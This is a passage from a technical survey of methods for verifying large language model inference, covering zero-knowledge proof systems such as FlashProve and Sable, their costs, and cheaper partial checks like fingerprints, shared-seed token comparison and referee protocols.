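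Using digits requires checking that each digit b is 0 or 1, which is true exactly when b(1 − b) = 0. A sumcheck can test millions of these conditions together. The verifier's random challenge gives each condition its own weight, and the prover shows that the weighted sum is zero. If any condition fails, the sum will almost certainly be nonzero. But committing to every digit of every number takes a lot of computation, so newer systems mostly use tables instead.

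### Lookup arguments

A lookup argument proves that values come from a published table. To prove that an exponential is correct, the prover shows that the pair (input, output) is a row in a table of exponentials, without computing the function inside the proof.

Sable uses a method called LogUp, which Ulrich Haböck published in 2022. Suppose the prover looks up the values a₁, a₂, … and commits to a count m(v) of how often it used each table entry v. The verifier then picks a random Z, and the prover shows that

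Σ 1/(Z − aᵢ) = Σ m(v)/(Z − v)

If the table contains 1, 2 and 3 and the prover looks up 2, 3 and 3, both sides are 1/(Z − 2) + 2/(Z − 3). If it looks up 5, the left side contains 1/(Z − 5), and no choice of counts produces that term on the right. The two sides can then agree for only a small fraction of the possible values of Z. Solberg puts this fraction at about 2⁻⁹³ for a batch of a billion lookups. To look up pairs, the verifier picks another random number β and merges each pair (u, v) into u + βv.

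The prover adds the fractions in pairs, then adds the results in pairs, and so on. A GKR proof covers all of these additions.

Rounding needs only a table of permitted remainders. To divide 300 by 8 and round halves up, the prover supplies the answer c = 38 and shows that

300 + 4 − 8c

is between 0 and 7. With c = 38 this is 0. With c = 37 it would be 8, and with c = 39 it would be −8, so neither passes.

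Sable proves softmax for a row of attention scores in four steps:

1. The prover commits to the position of the largest score, M.
2. For each score s, it looks up M − s in a table of exponentials. The table has no entries for negative numbers, so a lookup fails if any score is larger than M.
3. A sumcheck adds up the exponentials to get the denominator.
4. The prover looks up the reciprocal of the denominator's leading 16 bits, multiplies the attention output by it and rounds the result.

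Activation functions take one lookup per value. Sable combines all its fixed tables into one table of 2²⁶ (about 67 million) rows and tags each row with the function it belongs to.

Too many lookups can hide an invalid value. In a field of p elements, adding p copies of any number gives zero, so p lookups of the same invalid value would cancel out. A sequence of 16,384 tokens in Qwen2.5-32B needs about 7 × 10¹¹ lookups, more than 300 times p. Solberg therefore divides them into batches of at most 2³⁰, each with its own counts, so no value can appear p times in one batch.

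### Why values must not wrap around

Field arithmetic can also make a false rounding result look correct. Suppose the prover has to halve 10 modulo 97. The answer c should make 10 + 1 − 2c equal to 0 or 1, and c = 5 gives 1. But c = 54 gives 11 − 108 = −97, which is 0 modulo 97, so the prover could pass off 54 as half of 10. A second lookup prevents this by limiting c so that 2c stays below the modulus.

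Every step of the integer model needs such limits. In Sable, the sums in a matrix product can approach 2²⁹, and softmax denominators can reach 2³⁰. The prime p is about 2³⁰·⁹⁹, which leaves little room for the extra terms in a rounding check. Solberg proves that every expression in these checks stays below 2³⁰·⁹, except in one kind of rounding step, which has its own limit. For long contexts, Sable splits the weighted sums in attention into blocks of 4,096 tokens to keep each partial sum below 2²⁹.

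One normalisation step multiplies small sums of squares by a power of two to bring them into a standard range. If the sum is 130,050, multiplying it by 2¹⁴ gives p + 32,767, which equals 32,767 in the field. That value is inside the permitted range, so without another limit the prover could use the wrong scale and still pass. Sable prevents this by requiring the sum to be below 2¹⁶ before any such multiplication.

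A larger prime avoids most of this work. zkLLM and zkGPT, two earlier proof systems for language models, use primes of about 255 bits, which are large enough to represent any intermediate value. But each number takes up several machine words, which makes arithmetic slower. Small primes suit ordinary processors better, but the values at every step must stay within a limit.

### Commitments to the weights and the trace

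The example also left the claim Ã(2, 4) = 9 about the weights. A verifier without the weights can check this claim using a polynomial commitment. Like any commitment, it fixes the matrix, but it also lets the prover later prove the value of the matrix's extension at any point.

Sable's version works by repeated folding. The entries of A, written as a list, are (1, 2, 3, 4). Folding with 4 multiplies the first entry of each pair by 1 − 4 and the second by 4, then adds the two products. This gives −3 × 1 + 4 × 2 = 5 and −3 × 3 + 4 × 4 = 7. Folding (5, 7) with 2 gives −1 × 5 + 2 × 7 = 9, which is Ã(2, 4).

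The prover encodes the list with a Reed–Solomon code, which Maverick uses to turn small differences into differences at many positions. The prover then hashes the encoded numbers in groups and hashes the hashes in pairs until 128 remain. This structure, called a Merkle tree, lets the prover reveal any group later with a short chain of hashes that links it to the commitment.

Folding the encoded list gives the encoding of the folded list, so the verifier can check each fold at a few positions. In Sable it checks 153 random positions, and a false final value passes with probability at most about 2⁻⁷³. The folding runs alongside another sumcheck, so the folding numbers are new random challenges that the prover cannot prepare for.

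Sable commits to the trace in the same way, because the lookups and rounding checks refer to intermediate values that the verifier doesn't have. The prover runs the model forward and commits to every layer's values before it receives the random numbers for the lookups. It then runs the sumchecks layer by layer, from the last layer to the first.

One commitment to the weights works for every reply, but the verifier must know its source. With an open-weight model, anyone can recompute the commitment. With a closed model, the provider could commit to weights outside the range −127 to 127 and break the limits that prevent wrap-around. Solberg suggests a one-time proof that all the weights are in range, which would take about 3.3 × 10¹⁰ lookups, but he has not built it. The verifier also needs an independent source for the lookup tables, because a provider that supplied its own could redefine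 the functions in them.

### Hiding the weights

Each opened position reveals part of the encoded weights. One Sable proof opens 153 random positions in every column, with four numbers at each. Any half of a column's encoded numbers is enough to reconstruct the column, so about 20,000 proofs would expose a closed model's weights.

To prevent this, a prover can add random numbers to each column before encoding it and a random salt to each hash. The opened positions then reveal nothing about the weights, as long as there are enough random numbers to cover every position that will ever be opened. FlashProve hides its weights but can use one commitment for at most 688,127 batches of proofs. Song's system has no such limit because it checks the opened positions inside the proof and never shows them to the verifier.

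The sumcheck messages leak as well. In the example, the coefficients 40, 18 and 2 all depend on the weights. The prover can hide them with a random polynomial s of the same degree:

1. It commits to s and states s(0) + s(1).
2. The verifier picks a random number ρ.
3. The prover sends g + ρs instead of g, and the verifier checks its sum as before.
4. After the challenge, the prover reveals the value of s at that point, so the verifier can recover g(4).

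The verifier learns nothing about g except g(0) + g(1) and g(4), which the check needs. Other techniques have to hide the final values of Ã and B̃.

Solberg says the pieces needed to make Sable zero-knowledge are standard, but that combining them with a prover that works through the model layer by layer needs its own analysis. Song lists a similar gap. He has not yet completed a simulator for the faster version of his prover. To show that a proof reveals nothing, cryptographers construct a simulator, a procedure that produces convincing transcripts without knowing the secrets.

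### Replacing the live verifier with a hash

So far the verifier has sent random challenges in every round. A provider can't run such an exchange with every customer, and nobody else could check the result later. The usual solution, published by Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir in 1986, is for the prover to compute each challenge itself by hashing the statement and everything it has already sent.

In the example, the prover would hash the claimed value 3 and the polynomial g to get the challenge 4. Changing g would change the challenge, so the challenge is still fixed only after the message. If the hash left out a message, the prover could choose that message after learning the challenge. For example, a prover who knew the challenge would be 2 could send 46 + 9k + 5k² and get the false product accepted.

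The prover can now retry in private, varying the false polynomial each time. A cheat with a 2/97 chance per attempt would need only about 50 attempts on average. Sable uses about half a million challenges for a sequence of 4,096 tokens, and the chance that any particular one lets a false proof pass is at most 2⁻¹⁰³·⁴. A prover who computes 2⁶⁴ hashes therefore has at most about a 2⁻³⁹ chance of success.

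Part of that security comes from the computation each retry requires. Before the prover learns which 153 positions it must open, it has to find a number that makes a hash begin with 30 zero bits, which takes about a billion attempts. This lowers that step's error from 2⁻⁷³ to 2⁻¹⁰³.

These calculations treat the hash as a random oracle, a function whose outputs are random and can be learned only by querying it one input at a time. But a real hash function is a published program, so a circuit can contain a copy of it.

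### The 2025 attack on Fiat–Shamir

Cryptographers had long known that this assumption fails for some protocols, but they had designed those protocols to fail. In *How to Prove False Statements* (2025), Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov broke a standard proof system based on GKR. For any hash function, they could construct a circuit and a proof of a false claim about its output, and the verifier would accept the proof.

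The circuit contains the hash function and uses it to compute the verifier's challenge in advance. Suppose the challenge will be 4 and the prover wants to claim that the output is (0, 0). The circuit actually outputs (4, 3). The extension of (4, 3) at the point 4 is −3 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 0, the same as for (0, 0), so the verifier can't tell the two outputs apart. The Schwartz–Zippel lemma doesn't rule this out, because it applies only if the point is random and independent of the output.

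Khovratovich and colleagues also showed how to rewrite any circuit so that it computes the same function but lets the prover "prove" any output. Security therefore depends on how the circuit is written as well as on which function it computes.

One remedy is to keep the circuit from computing the hash, either by limiting the number of layers or by choosing a hash function too complex for the circuit. Another is to have someone other than the prover choose the circuit in advance, so that others can inspect it for a hidden copy of the hash.

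The Schneier on Security post *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol* describes the result as exciting in theory but unlikely to lead to practical attacks, because the circuits are still highly contrived. However, the result rules out a general proof that the Fiat–Shamir method is secure.

This attack is unlikely to work on a single Sable proof, because an ordinary transformer has no reason to compute a cryptographic hash and Sable's verifier checks every proof against a published description of the function. But Solberg plans to shrink the proofs by recursion, which means proving that the verifier accepted a longer proof. The verifier mostly computes BLAKE3 hashes, so the recursive circuit must contain BLAKE3, which Sable also uses to derive its challenges. The first remedy is therefore unavailable unless the outer proof uses a different hash, and Solberg intends to keep BLAKE3 throughout.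 Security would then depend on the circuit being fixed and public.

### What machine-checked proofs cover

Mathematical arguments about these protocols are long, and a small mistake can make a system worthless. Some developers therefore write them in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. According to Solberg, FlashProve's developers proved in Lean that their protocol is complete, sound and zero-knowledge. They tested the C++ and GPU programs that carry it out, but did not prove them correct.

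Song's Lean code contains 696 definitions and theorems, with no steps left unproved. It covers the soundness of each round, the rule for sampling tokens, causal masking (which stops a token from using later ones), six of the building blocks for model operations, and versions of the verifier that can run inside Lean. He labels every claim in his paper as machine-checked, proved on paper, measured, estimated or assumed.

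The theorems still depend on assumptions about the hash function, so a machine-checked proof that models the hash as a random oracle offers no protection against the 2025 attack. The programs may also contain errors. The verifier's code matters most for soundness, because a bug there can make it accept a false statement. A bug in the prover can make honest proofs fail or leak secrets, but it can't make a correct verifier accept a false statement.

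Sable has no machine-checked proof. Solberg says that one step of his security argument, which combines commitments to columns of different lengths, does not follow directly from any published theorem. He relies on tests to check the software. Using a small model, he altered each message of a proof in turn and confirmed that the verifier rejected every altered version. He also tested proofs made with the wrong weights and replies that didn't follow from the seed.

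Random alterations are unlikely to expose a flaw in the rules, such as a missing limit on wrap-around. During development, a search for values that exploit wrap-around found some that passed two of Sable's rounding lookups. Solberg added a limit to exclude them, and he now tests such cases with deliberate forgeries. One forgery uses the wrong scale for a row of queries or keys, which changes every token the small model generates. The verifier rejects it, but would accept it if the rule used a simpler form of the same inequality, in which one term can exceed p. Honest proofs would pass under either form, so running the system normally would never reveal the mistake.

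## Zero-knowledge proof systems for language models and their costs

To prove its replies, a provider commits to the model's weights, serves each reply, builds a proof and sends the proof to someone who checks it. The prototype FlashProve shows the resources each step takes for a large model. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve. Anthropic built it with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare, and they tested it on Llama 4 Maverick. The work is unfinished, and Constantin quotes Anthropic's description of it as "intermediate progress".

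### Committing to the weights

The provider commits to the weights once. For Maverick this takes about 39 minutes, according to Pogorelec, and each customer downloads the 6.5 MB result.

At 24 requests per batch, FlashProve's limit of 688,127 batches per commitment allows about 16.5 million requests. A single GPU would take almost five years to prove that many, but a thousand GPUs would take less than two days. The provider would then need a new commitment, which would take another 39 minutes of computing, a trivial amount at that scale. Because two hiding commitments to the same weights look unrelated, customers would also need evidence that the model hadn't changed.

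### Serving first and proving later

The customer doesn't have to wait for the proof. The prover works from the finished text, so it can collect many requests and prove them together.

The prover runs on one Nvidia H100 with 80 GB of memory. Maverick's weights take up about 200 GB even at 4 bits each, so the prover keeps them in the host computer's memory (about 290 GB is needed) and sends them to the GPU roughly one layer at a time.

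Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, gives speeds for several batch sizes. A single request of 1,024 tokens runs at 17.41 tokens per second and takes about 59 seconds. A batch of 24 runs at 111.23 tokens per second and takes about 221 seconds. Each extra request adds only about seven seconds because about 50 seconds of the total is fixed overhead shared by the whole batch. A batch of 64 reaches 123.31 tokens per second, so most of the benefit of batching is already present at 24, and Anthropic's performance guide warns that 64 is unreliable on 80 GB cards.

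### Proving only the experts a token used

Maverick uses about 16 billion of its 400 billion parameters for each token. In its mixture-of-experts layers, a small weight matrix called the router scores the experts, and the scores determine which of them process the token. If a proof covered every expert for every token, most of the work would be wasted. But if it listed the experts used for each token, it would reveal something about the router's weights. A zero-knowledge proof therefore has to hide which experts were used, and even its length must not depend on them.

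A sumcheck can avoid both problems by treating all the experts as one large sum. Let S(t, e) be 1 if token t uses expert e and 0 otherwise, and let W(e, i, j) be the entries of expert e's weight matrix. Output j for token t is then

y(t, j) = Σ S(t, e) x(t, i) W(e, i, j)

where the sum runs over all experts e and all input positions i. This formula is the same whatever the router chose, so the verifier can follow the protocol without knowing S. The prover commits to S along with the rest of the trace, and it can skip every term in which S is zero. At the end, it has to back up one claim each about S, x and W, using its commitments.

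The proof must also show that S follows from the router's scores. Otherwise a provider could save money by using fewer experts. In Sable, Solberg handles this with a threshold that the selected experts' scores must reach and the other experts' scores must not exceed. He tested the method on Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses 8 of the 128 experts in each layer for every token.

Some of the work still involves all the weights, because the commitment covers every expert and a batch of prompts is likely to use nearly all of them. Several prompts can share this work. Sable took only 2.15 times as long to prove four sequences of Qwen3-30B-A3B as to prove one, and the ratio was 2.74 for Qwen2.5-32B, which uses all its weights for every token.

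### Checking the proof

For each request, the customer downloads an 18.78 MB proof and verifies it on an ordinary processor, without a GPU or the model's weights. Verification takes about 21 seconds with one processor thread and still takes about 17 seconds with 24.

Anthropic released two verifiers, a fast one in C++ for everyday use and a slow one in Lean for reference. The soundness theorem applies directly to the Lean version, and both verifiers gave the same answer on every test proof. According to Pogorelec, Anthropic does not promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code all describe the same system, so people have to compare them by hand. Constantin says that Claude helped build FlashProve, and that the team wrote machine-checked proofs partly because Claude's choices can be hard to audit.

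### What a FlashProve proof covers

By default, each proof checks one output token. It shows that the committed model gives this token the highest score after the text in the window, which can be up to 1,024 tokens long. The proof treats that text as input and doesn't show which model wrote it.

The headline speed of about 110 tokens per second therefore counts mostly tokens the model read. A batch of 24 proofs checks 24 output tokens in about 221 seconds, or about nine seconds per token. Proving a 500-token reply one token at a time would take about 77 minutes of GPU time and produce more than 9 GB of proofs.

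FlashProve's optional looser check avoids this by covering every token of a stored reply. Solberg lists other omissions. FlashProve does not check sampling, so a provider that picks tokens at random cannot prove that it used the agreed seed. A provider can also cut a reply short and still get a valid proof, because the beginning of a valid reply passes as a complete one. The limit of 1,024 tokens, about two pages of text, rules out long documents and most long conversations.

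### Sable's longer statement

Sable's proofs cover every token of a reply, including how the server sampled it. They also show that the reply ended legitimately, either with a stop token from the model or at the agreed maximum length. Solberg has proved sequences of up to 16,384 tokens.

Sable gives up some secrecy. Its proofs leak the model's weights, which limits it to open-weight models. They also require the customer to see the full sequence of tokens, so the provider can't keep its system prompt secret. Whoever checks a batch needs all the prompts and replies in it, so a provider could batch several requests from one customer, but not requests from different customers.

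Sable's F also differs slightly from ordinary sampling, because it can never pick a token that is less than about 1/8,000 as likely as the most likely one. No proof can force a provider to answer, so a provider that doesn't want to send the reply a seed produces could refuse the request and hope for a better seed on the next attempt. Solberg suggests that customers count refusals for each prompt.

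On one Nvidia RTX PRO 6000, proving 4,096 tokens of Qwen2.5-32B took 92.5 seconds. This excludes a one-time compilation of about 24 minutes per machine. Only 16 of the tokens were output, but proving time depends on the total length, so the split between input and output hardly matters.

### DeepProve and earlier systems

DeepProve also covers whole replies, but for much smaller models. Gailly and colleagues report speeds of about 174 tokens per minute for GPT-2 and 86 for Gemma 3, with checking times of 1 to 3.7 seconds. Spreading the work across several machines raised the speed to as much as 1,855 tokens per minute. Lagrange, DeepProve's developer, says the system protects the model's weights.

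ZKML, a 2024 system by Bing-Jyue Chen and colleagues, translates a model into a circuit for Halo2, a general-purpose proof system. It can prove the computations of many kinds of model, but general-purpose circuits typically have to represent every multiplication in a matrix product, a requirement that the sumcheck protocol avoids.

zkLLM, by Haochen Sun and colleagues, was designed for language models. It combines sumchecks with lookups and has a dedicated protocol for attention. By Solberg's account, it proved a pass of the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 over 2,048 tokens in 803 seconds, after 986 seconds to commit to the weights. Gailly and colleagues describe zkLLM more narrowly, as a system that focuses on specific components such as softmax. Even on Solberg's reading, zkLLM approximates the nonlinear functions and doesn't specify the exact integer model that a server would have to run.

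Each new architecture also takes extra work. DeepProve needed separate methods for GPT-2's and Gemma 3's versions of attention and normalisation, and Solberg had to extend Sable for Qwen3. In *OpenLLM*, Yang, Ren and colleagues (2026) try to reduce this work by writing a proof for each basic operation once, then combining the operations to suit the model.

### The figures side by side

| System and model | What one proof covers | Hides the weights? | Proving time and hardware | Proof size | Checking time |
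|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlashProve, Llama 4 Maverick | By default, one output token after up to 1,024 tokens of text | Yes | About 221 s for 24 proofs, one H100 | 18.78 MB | 17 s on 24 threads, 21 s on one |
| Sable, Qwen2.5-32B | Whole reply, 4,096 tokens with the prompt | No | 92.5 s, one RTX PRO 6000 | 134.8 MiB | 18.8 s on one core |
| Sable, Qwen2.5-32B | Whole reply, 16,384 tokens with the prompt | No | 397.5 s, one RTX PRO 6000 | 345.7 MiB | 40.2 s on one core |
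| Sable, Qwen3-30B-A3B | Whole reply, 4,096 tokens with the prompt | No | 84.7 s, one RTX PRO 6000 | 106.2 MiB | 20.2 s on one core |
| DeepProve, GPT-2 | Whole reply | Yes | 174 tokens per minute | – | 1–3.7 s |
| DeepProve, Gemma 3 | Whole reply | Yes | 86 tokens per minute | – | 1–3.7 s |
| zkLLM, Llama 2 13B | One pass over 2,048 tokens | Yes | 803 s, one A100 | Short | – |

The proving times can't be compared directly because the systems prove different statements about models of very different sizes. Solberg adjusts for size by dividing the proving time by both the number of parameters and the number of tokens. The result is 30.2 picoseconds for zkLLM, 0.56 for FlashProve (counting only active parameters) and 0.48 to 0.75 for Sable on Qwen2.5-32B. Sable's figure for Qwen3-30B-A3B is higher, at 3.36 to 6.27, because attention and the commitment to all the weights take the same time no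 matter how few experts each token uses.

These adjusted figures still don't reflect differences in what each proof covers. FlashProve's includes zero knowledge, while Sable's includes sampling and longer contexts. Sable also ran on a GPU with 3.5 times as many general-purpose cores as the A100 that ran zkLLM, so part of the improvement since 2024 comes from hardware rather than better proofs.

Published overheads are even harder to compare, because each depends on how fast the model runs without proofs. Anthropic compared FlashProve with vLLM running an 8-bit version of Maverick on eight H100s. Proving took about 72 times as much GPU time as serving, and about 94 times at the heaviest load tested. Sable's headline overhead for Qwen2.5-32B is 41 to 50 times, but Solberg measured it against his own integer serving software. Against a well-optimised FP8 server, the overhead for 4,096 tokens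 is about 90 times, similar to FlashProve's.

For Qwen3-30B-A3B, Sable's reported overhead is only 17× at 4,096 tokens, mainly because Solberg's software serves this model slowly, taking 201 milliseconds to generate each token. Relative to prompt processing time alone, the overhead is 41×.

noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* describes the launch of Attestable, a startup that says it has made practical zero-knowledge proofs possible. The company labels its own benchmarks, run on a single H100, as alpha results. noze also cites a 2025 preprint's figure of 150 seconds per token for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on one processor core, but does not describe the experimental setup.

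### Where the overhead comes from

Matrix multiplication accounts for most of the computation in running a model, but the sumcheck protocol makes it a small part of proving that the model was run correctly. The prover spends most of its time committing to the execution trace and proving lookups.

For 4,096 tokens of Qwen2.5-32B, Sable commits to about 83 billion intermediate values and makes 108 billion lookups. This is about 26 million lookups per token, while running the model takes roughly 32 billion multiplications per token, or 1,200 for every lookup. But a lookup takes far more computation than one of those multiplications, because the prover has to add up fractions in Sable's larger field, where one multiplication can take up to 16 ordinary 31-bit multiplications. The GPU's matrix units, which speed up 8-bit multiplication, help little with this arithmetic.

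Encoding and hashing the trace for the commitments adds more work. The full trace doesn't fit in memory, so Sable also recomputes parts of it later. In timings of Sable on eight layers, the pass that runs the sumchecks and lookups took about two-thirds of the time. Committing to the trace and opening the commitments took the rest.

Attention becomes the main problem in long contexts because every pair of tokens in every attention head needs its own committed value and lookup. Doubling the sequence length therefore roughly quadruples this part of the work. Sable took 1.57 times as long to prove one sequence of 16,384 tokens as to prove four sequences of 4,096. In some newer models, most layers attend only to nearby tokens, which would remove most of these lookups.

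### Which costs have fallen fastest

Proving time has fallen the most. In February 2026, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) cited zkLLM and described zero-knowledge proofs as thousands of times slower than ordinary inference and infeasible for large models. By November, FlashProve had reduced proving time to less than 100 times that of ordinary inference, for a model 30 times larger than zkLLM's.

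Constantin reports that the only earlier proof of Maverick inference took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens. FlashProve is about 900 times faster on a single request and 5,700 times faster in batches of 24, although some of the speedup may come from different hardware.

The improvement came from several changes, including sumchecks, lookups, Sable's smaller prime and better GPU programming. In one round of optimization, Solberg cut the time for a 4,096-token proof from 134 to 101 seconds, largely by recording the GPU's instructions for one layer and replaying them for the others, so that the GPU spent less time waiting for the CPU.

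Proofs have become larger, however. zkLLM produces short proofs using commitments based on elliptic curves, which a large quantum computer could break. FlashProve and Sable use hash functions, which should resist quantum attacks but lead to proofs of many megabytes. Solberg has reduced Sable's proof for 4,096 tokens from 360 to 134.8 MiB and hopes to shrink it much further with recursion. He estimates that proving the verifier's hashes would add about 6% to the proving time. That estimate excludes the verifier's other arithmetic, and he has not yet built the rest of the recursion.

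### Whether cost rules out routine use

In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) call the overhead of full proofs prohibitive and propose checking random parts of a recorded run instead. Their objection still holds for a provider that wants to prove every reply, because an overhead of 72 to 94 times would require at least 72 extra GPUs for every GPU that serves customers.

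Proving replies after sending them removes the wait but doesn't reduce the total work. It also lets the provider use GPUs that would otherwise be idle. If a provider's GPUs are idle for a quarter of the day, that time would be enough to prove about 0.4% of the replies at FlashProve's overhead. Larger batches wouldn't raise that share much, because FlashProve speeds up by only another 11% when the batch grows from 24 to 64.

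Proving a random share of replies is more promising. If the provider proves one reply in a thousand, the extra GPU time is only 7–9%. A provider that cheated on 3,000 replies would have a 95% chance of having to prove at least one of them. This works only if the provider can't predict which replies the verifier will choose, can't change a reply afterwards, and fails the check if a proof is missing. FlashProve's default setting would weaken the check because a single matching token would pass, and a cheaper model often picks the same token as the real one. Random selection also does little against an intruder who alters one important reply, because the verifier would probably not ask for a proof of it.

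A customer could instead pay for proofs of only the most important replies. At a public price of $2.50 per GPU-hour, a Sable proof of 4,096 tokens costs 6.4 cents, or 4.4 cents per sequence in a batch of four. That is about $11 to $16 per million tokens, which is expensive for casual conversation but very little for a reply that authorises a large payment. A proof of 16,384 tokens costs 28 cents.

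A customer would want the proof before making a payment. Sable takes a little under two minutes to prove and check a 4,096-token sequence. FlashProve takes about 76 seconds for a single request, but its default setting covers only one token. An intruder might change any digit of the account number, so a proof of one token could miss the change.

Costs may well keep falling. At the *AViD Workshop 2026*, Bing-Jyue Chen, the lead author of ZKML, described how his group and others had narrowed the gap between proving and inference over the previous two years. The workshop's organisers consider real-time proofs for frontier models increasingly plausible in the coming years. A provider would need the overhead to fall from 70–95 to about one to prove replies as fast as it serves them on the same number of GPUs. With more GPUs, it could keep up before the overhead fell that far, but it would have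 to pay for them.

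## Partial checks: re-running, fingerprints and sampled proofs

Full proofs currently take too much compute for most replies, so verifiers will have to accept weaker evidence. The checks that need less compute either test only part of the computation or rely on a party that can run the model itself.

### Making cheating hopeless or unprofitable

A full proof has a soundness error so small that even a huge number of retries would almost certainly fail, so it works regardless of the cheat's motives. Many partial checks have only a modest chance of detecting cheating, say 5% per reply. A cheat will usually get away with it once, so such a check works only if the cheating continues and the loss from getting caught exceeds the savings from cheating.

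Suppose a share s of the work is bad, and the verifier checks k parts chosen independently at random. Each sample misses the bad work with probability 1 − s, so the chance of catching the cheat is

1 − (1 − s)ᵏ

If a fraction s = 0.01 of the work is corrupted, k = 100 samples will catch the cheat about 63% of the time. With s = 0.5 and k = 105, the cheat escapes with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁵. If only one part in a million is bad, 100 samples will catch it about once in 10,000 tries. Sampling can therefore give a weak or a strong guarantee, depending on how much of the work the cheat has to corrupt.

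*Seal, Then Sample* gives a condition for deterrence. Let g be the gain from cheating once, a the probability of an audit, p the probability that an audit detects the cheating, and F the penalty. Cheating has a negative expected return only if

a × p × F > g

If the verifier audits every reply and p is 3/161, or about 1.9%, the penalty must be at least 54 times the gain, or 537 times if the verifier audits only one reply in ten. Someone also has to be able to collect the penalty. A fine that a company pays won't deter an intruder who tampers with its server.

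### Re-running the model

A verifier that has the model's weights can repeat the computation by processing the whole finished reply in one pass. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *VeriLLM*, estimate that this takes about 1% of the computing resources used for the original inference. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, report a smaller gain, with tokens often processed three to five times faster than they are generated. The efficiency gain probably depends on the provider, since a busy server that decodes many requests together already uses its GPUs fairly well.

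Because of rounding, the verifier usually can't expect identical numbers. In *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025), the provider attaches a fingerprint that allows for small differences. For every 32 new tokens, the provider takes the last layer's output vectors and keeps only the 128 largest numbers. Large numbers are more stable than small ones, which often result from two larger numbers nearly cancelling. The provider encodes the numbers and their positions as a polynomial, which takes 258 bytes instead of 262 KB for the full vectors. The verifier runs the model, finds its own largest numbers and compares them with the fingerprint.

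In a test with 2,000 prompts and four models of 8 to 70 billion parameters, this check accepted every honest run and rejected every substitution. It also detected 16-bit arithmetic passed off as 32-bit and three hidden system prompts, one of which told the model to always praise tacos. Changing the type of GPU or the attention software caused no false alarms.

Coarser formats are harder to detect. Ong and colleagues found only a small margin between FP8 and BF16, and did not test compression of the stored attention values.

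The fingerprint also doesn't show which model chose the tokens. A provider can write the reply with a small model, run the large model over it once and submit a genuine fingerprint. This can save compute, although Karvonen and colleagues argue that a provider who has to run the correct model anyway saves nothing. The large model processes the finished reply in one parallel pass, which takes less compute than generating it token by token. Verification relies on the same shortcut.

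### Comparing tokens under a shared seed

Karvonen and colleagues close this gap with Token-DiFR, which checks the choice of tokens directly. Many servers pick a token by adding random noise to every token's score and taking the highest total. A verifier that knows the random seed can generate the same noise and work out which token the provider should have picked. In honest runs, more than 98% of tokens match the verifier's result.

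When the tokens differ, the verifier measures the gap between their totals. If the verifier's token has a total of 15.30 and the provider's has 15.28, rounding could easily explain the difference. A total of 12 for the provider's token would be much more suspicious. The verifier caps extreme gaps, averages the gaps over many tokens and compares the result with the average from honest runs.

The table shows how well this worked for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of three models tested. The scores cover only thresholds that flag fewer than 1% of honest batches. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

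| Change | 100 tokens | 300 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 3,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong sampling seed | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4-bit weights | 0.79 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Stored attention values in FP8 | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The test missed the temperature change because the honest runs came from two types of GPU and varied too much. When the verifier used the same hardware and software as the provider, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect the change.

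These results apply to batches, not individual replies. In honest runs on one type of GPU, about one token in a thousand had a gap above 4, so a single token altered by an intruder might not stand out.

A second method, Activation-DiFR, needs far fewer tokens. The provider compresses the model's internal vectors by multiplying them by a random matrix, then sends the result as a fingerprint. This detected 4-bit weights almost perfectly from two tokens and FP8 attention values from 16. It needs 25–75% less data than TOPLOC for the same accuracy but, like TOPLOC, doesn't check how the provider chose the tokens.

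Token-DiFR needs no seed at temperature zero, where the model always picks the highest-scoring token. In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues used this setting to test five public services offering Llama 3.1 8B, with about 500,000 tokens from each. Groq's results were close to the 16-bit reference, and SiliconFlow's matched the FP8 format it advertised. The other three differed more, but two used an older prompt template, which probably explains much of the difference. A dishonest provider could pass this test by running the advertised model only for requests at temperature zero.

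Both methods require the weights, so customers can't use them on closed models. The developer of a closed model can still use them to check its own servers. Karvonen and colleagues cite a bug at Anthropic that kept the most likely tokens from being picked and went undetected for weeks.

Customers who pay someone else to do the re-running also have to make sure it happens. Most replies are computed as claimed, so a verifier can approve everything without checking and nearly always be right. In VeriLLM, a system by Wang and colleagues, verifiers must submit randomly selected values from their own run, and commit to them before seeing anyone else's. The system also makes verification jobs look like ordinary inference jobs. It still relies on most verifiers in the whole network being honest.

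### Two servers and a referee

A customer without the weights can ask two servers for the same reply. If the replies differ, a referee can find out which server is wrong without running the model. Anchuri and colleagues adapt a method by Canetti, Riva and Rothblum that works as long as one of the servers is honest:

1. Each server commits to its trace. Alongside every value, it includes a hash of all the earlier values.
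2. The referee compares the entries halfway through the two traces. If they match, the hashes show that everything before that point matches too, so the first disagreement is in the second half. Otherwise it is at the midpoint or earlier.
3. The referee keeps halving the remaining range until it finds the first value on which the servers disagree.
4. It recomputes that value from the earlier values, which both servers accept, and the committed weights.

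Suppose the traces have eight values and first differ at the sixth. The referee checks the fourth value, then the sixth, then the fifth, and recomputes the sixth. A trace of 600 billion values would take about 40 rounds.

The servers do little work beyond running the model and hashing the trace, but the customer has to pay for the inference twice. If both servers give the same wrong reply, no dispute arises and the error goes undetected. This is a serious problem for closed models, since one company would probably control both servers. The method also needs exact arithmetic, or rounding could make two honest servers disagree.

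### Opening a random path through the trace

Anchuri and colleagues also propose a check that needs only one server. The provider commits to its trace, and the verifier picks a number in the output layer at random. The provider reveals that number, along with the previous layer's numbers and the weights that produced it. The verifier recomputes the number, picks one of its inputs at random and repeats the check, layer by layer, until it reaches the prompt.

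The check follows a whole path because different models often behave almost identically in their early layers. A single test at a random position could easily fall in those layers and find nothing wrong.

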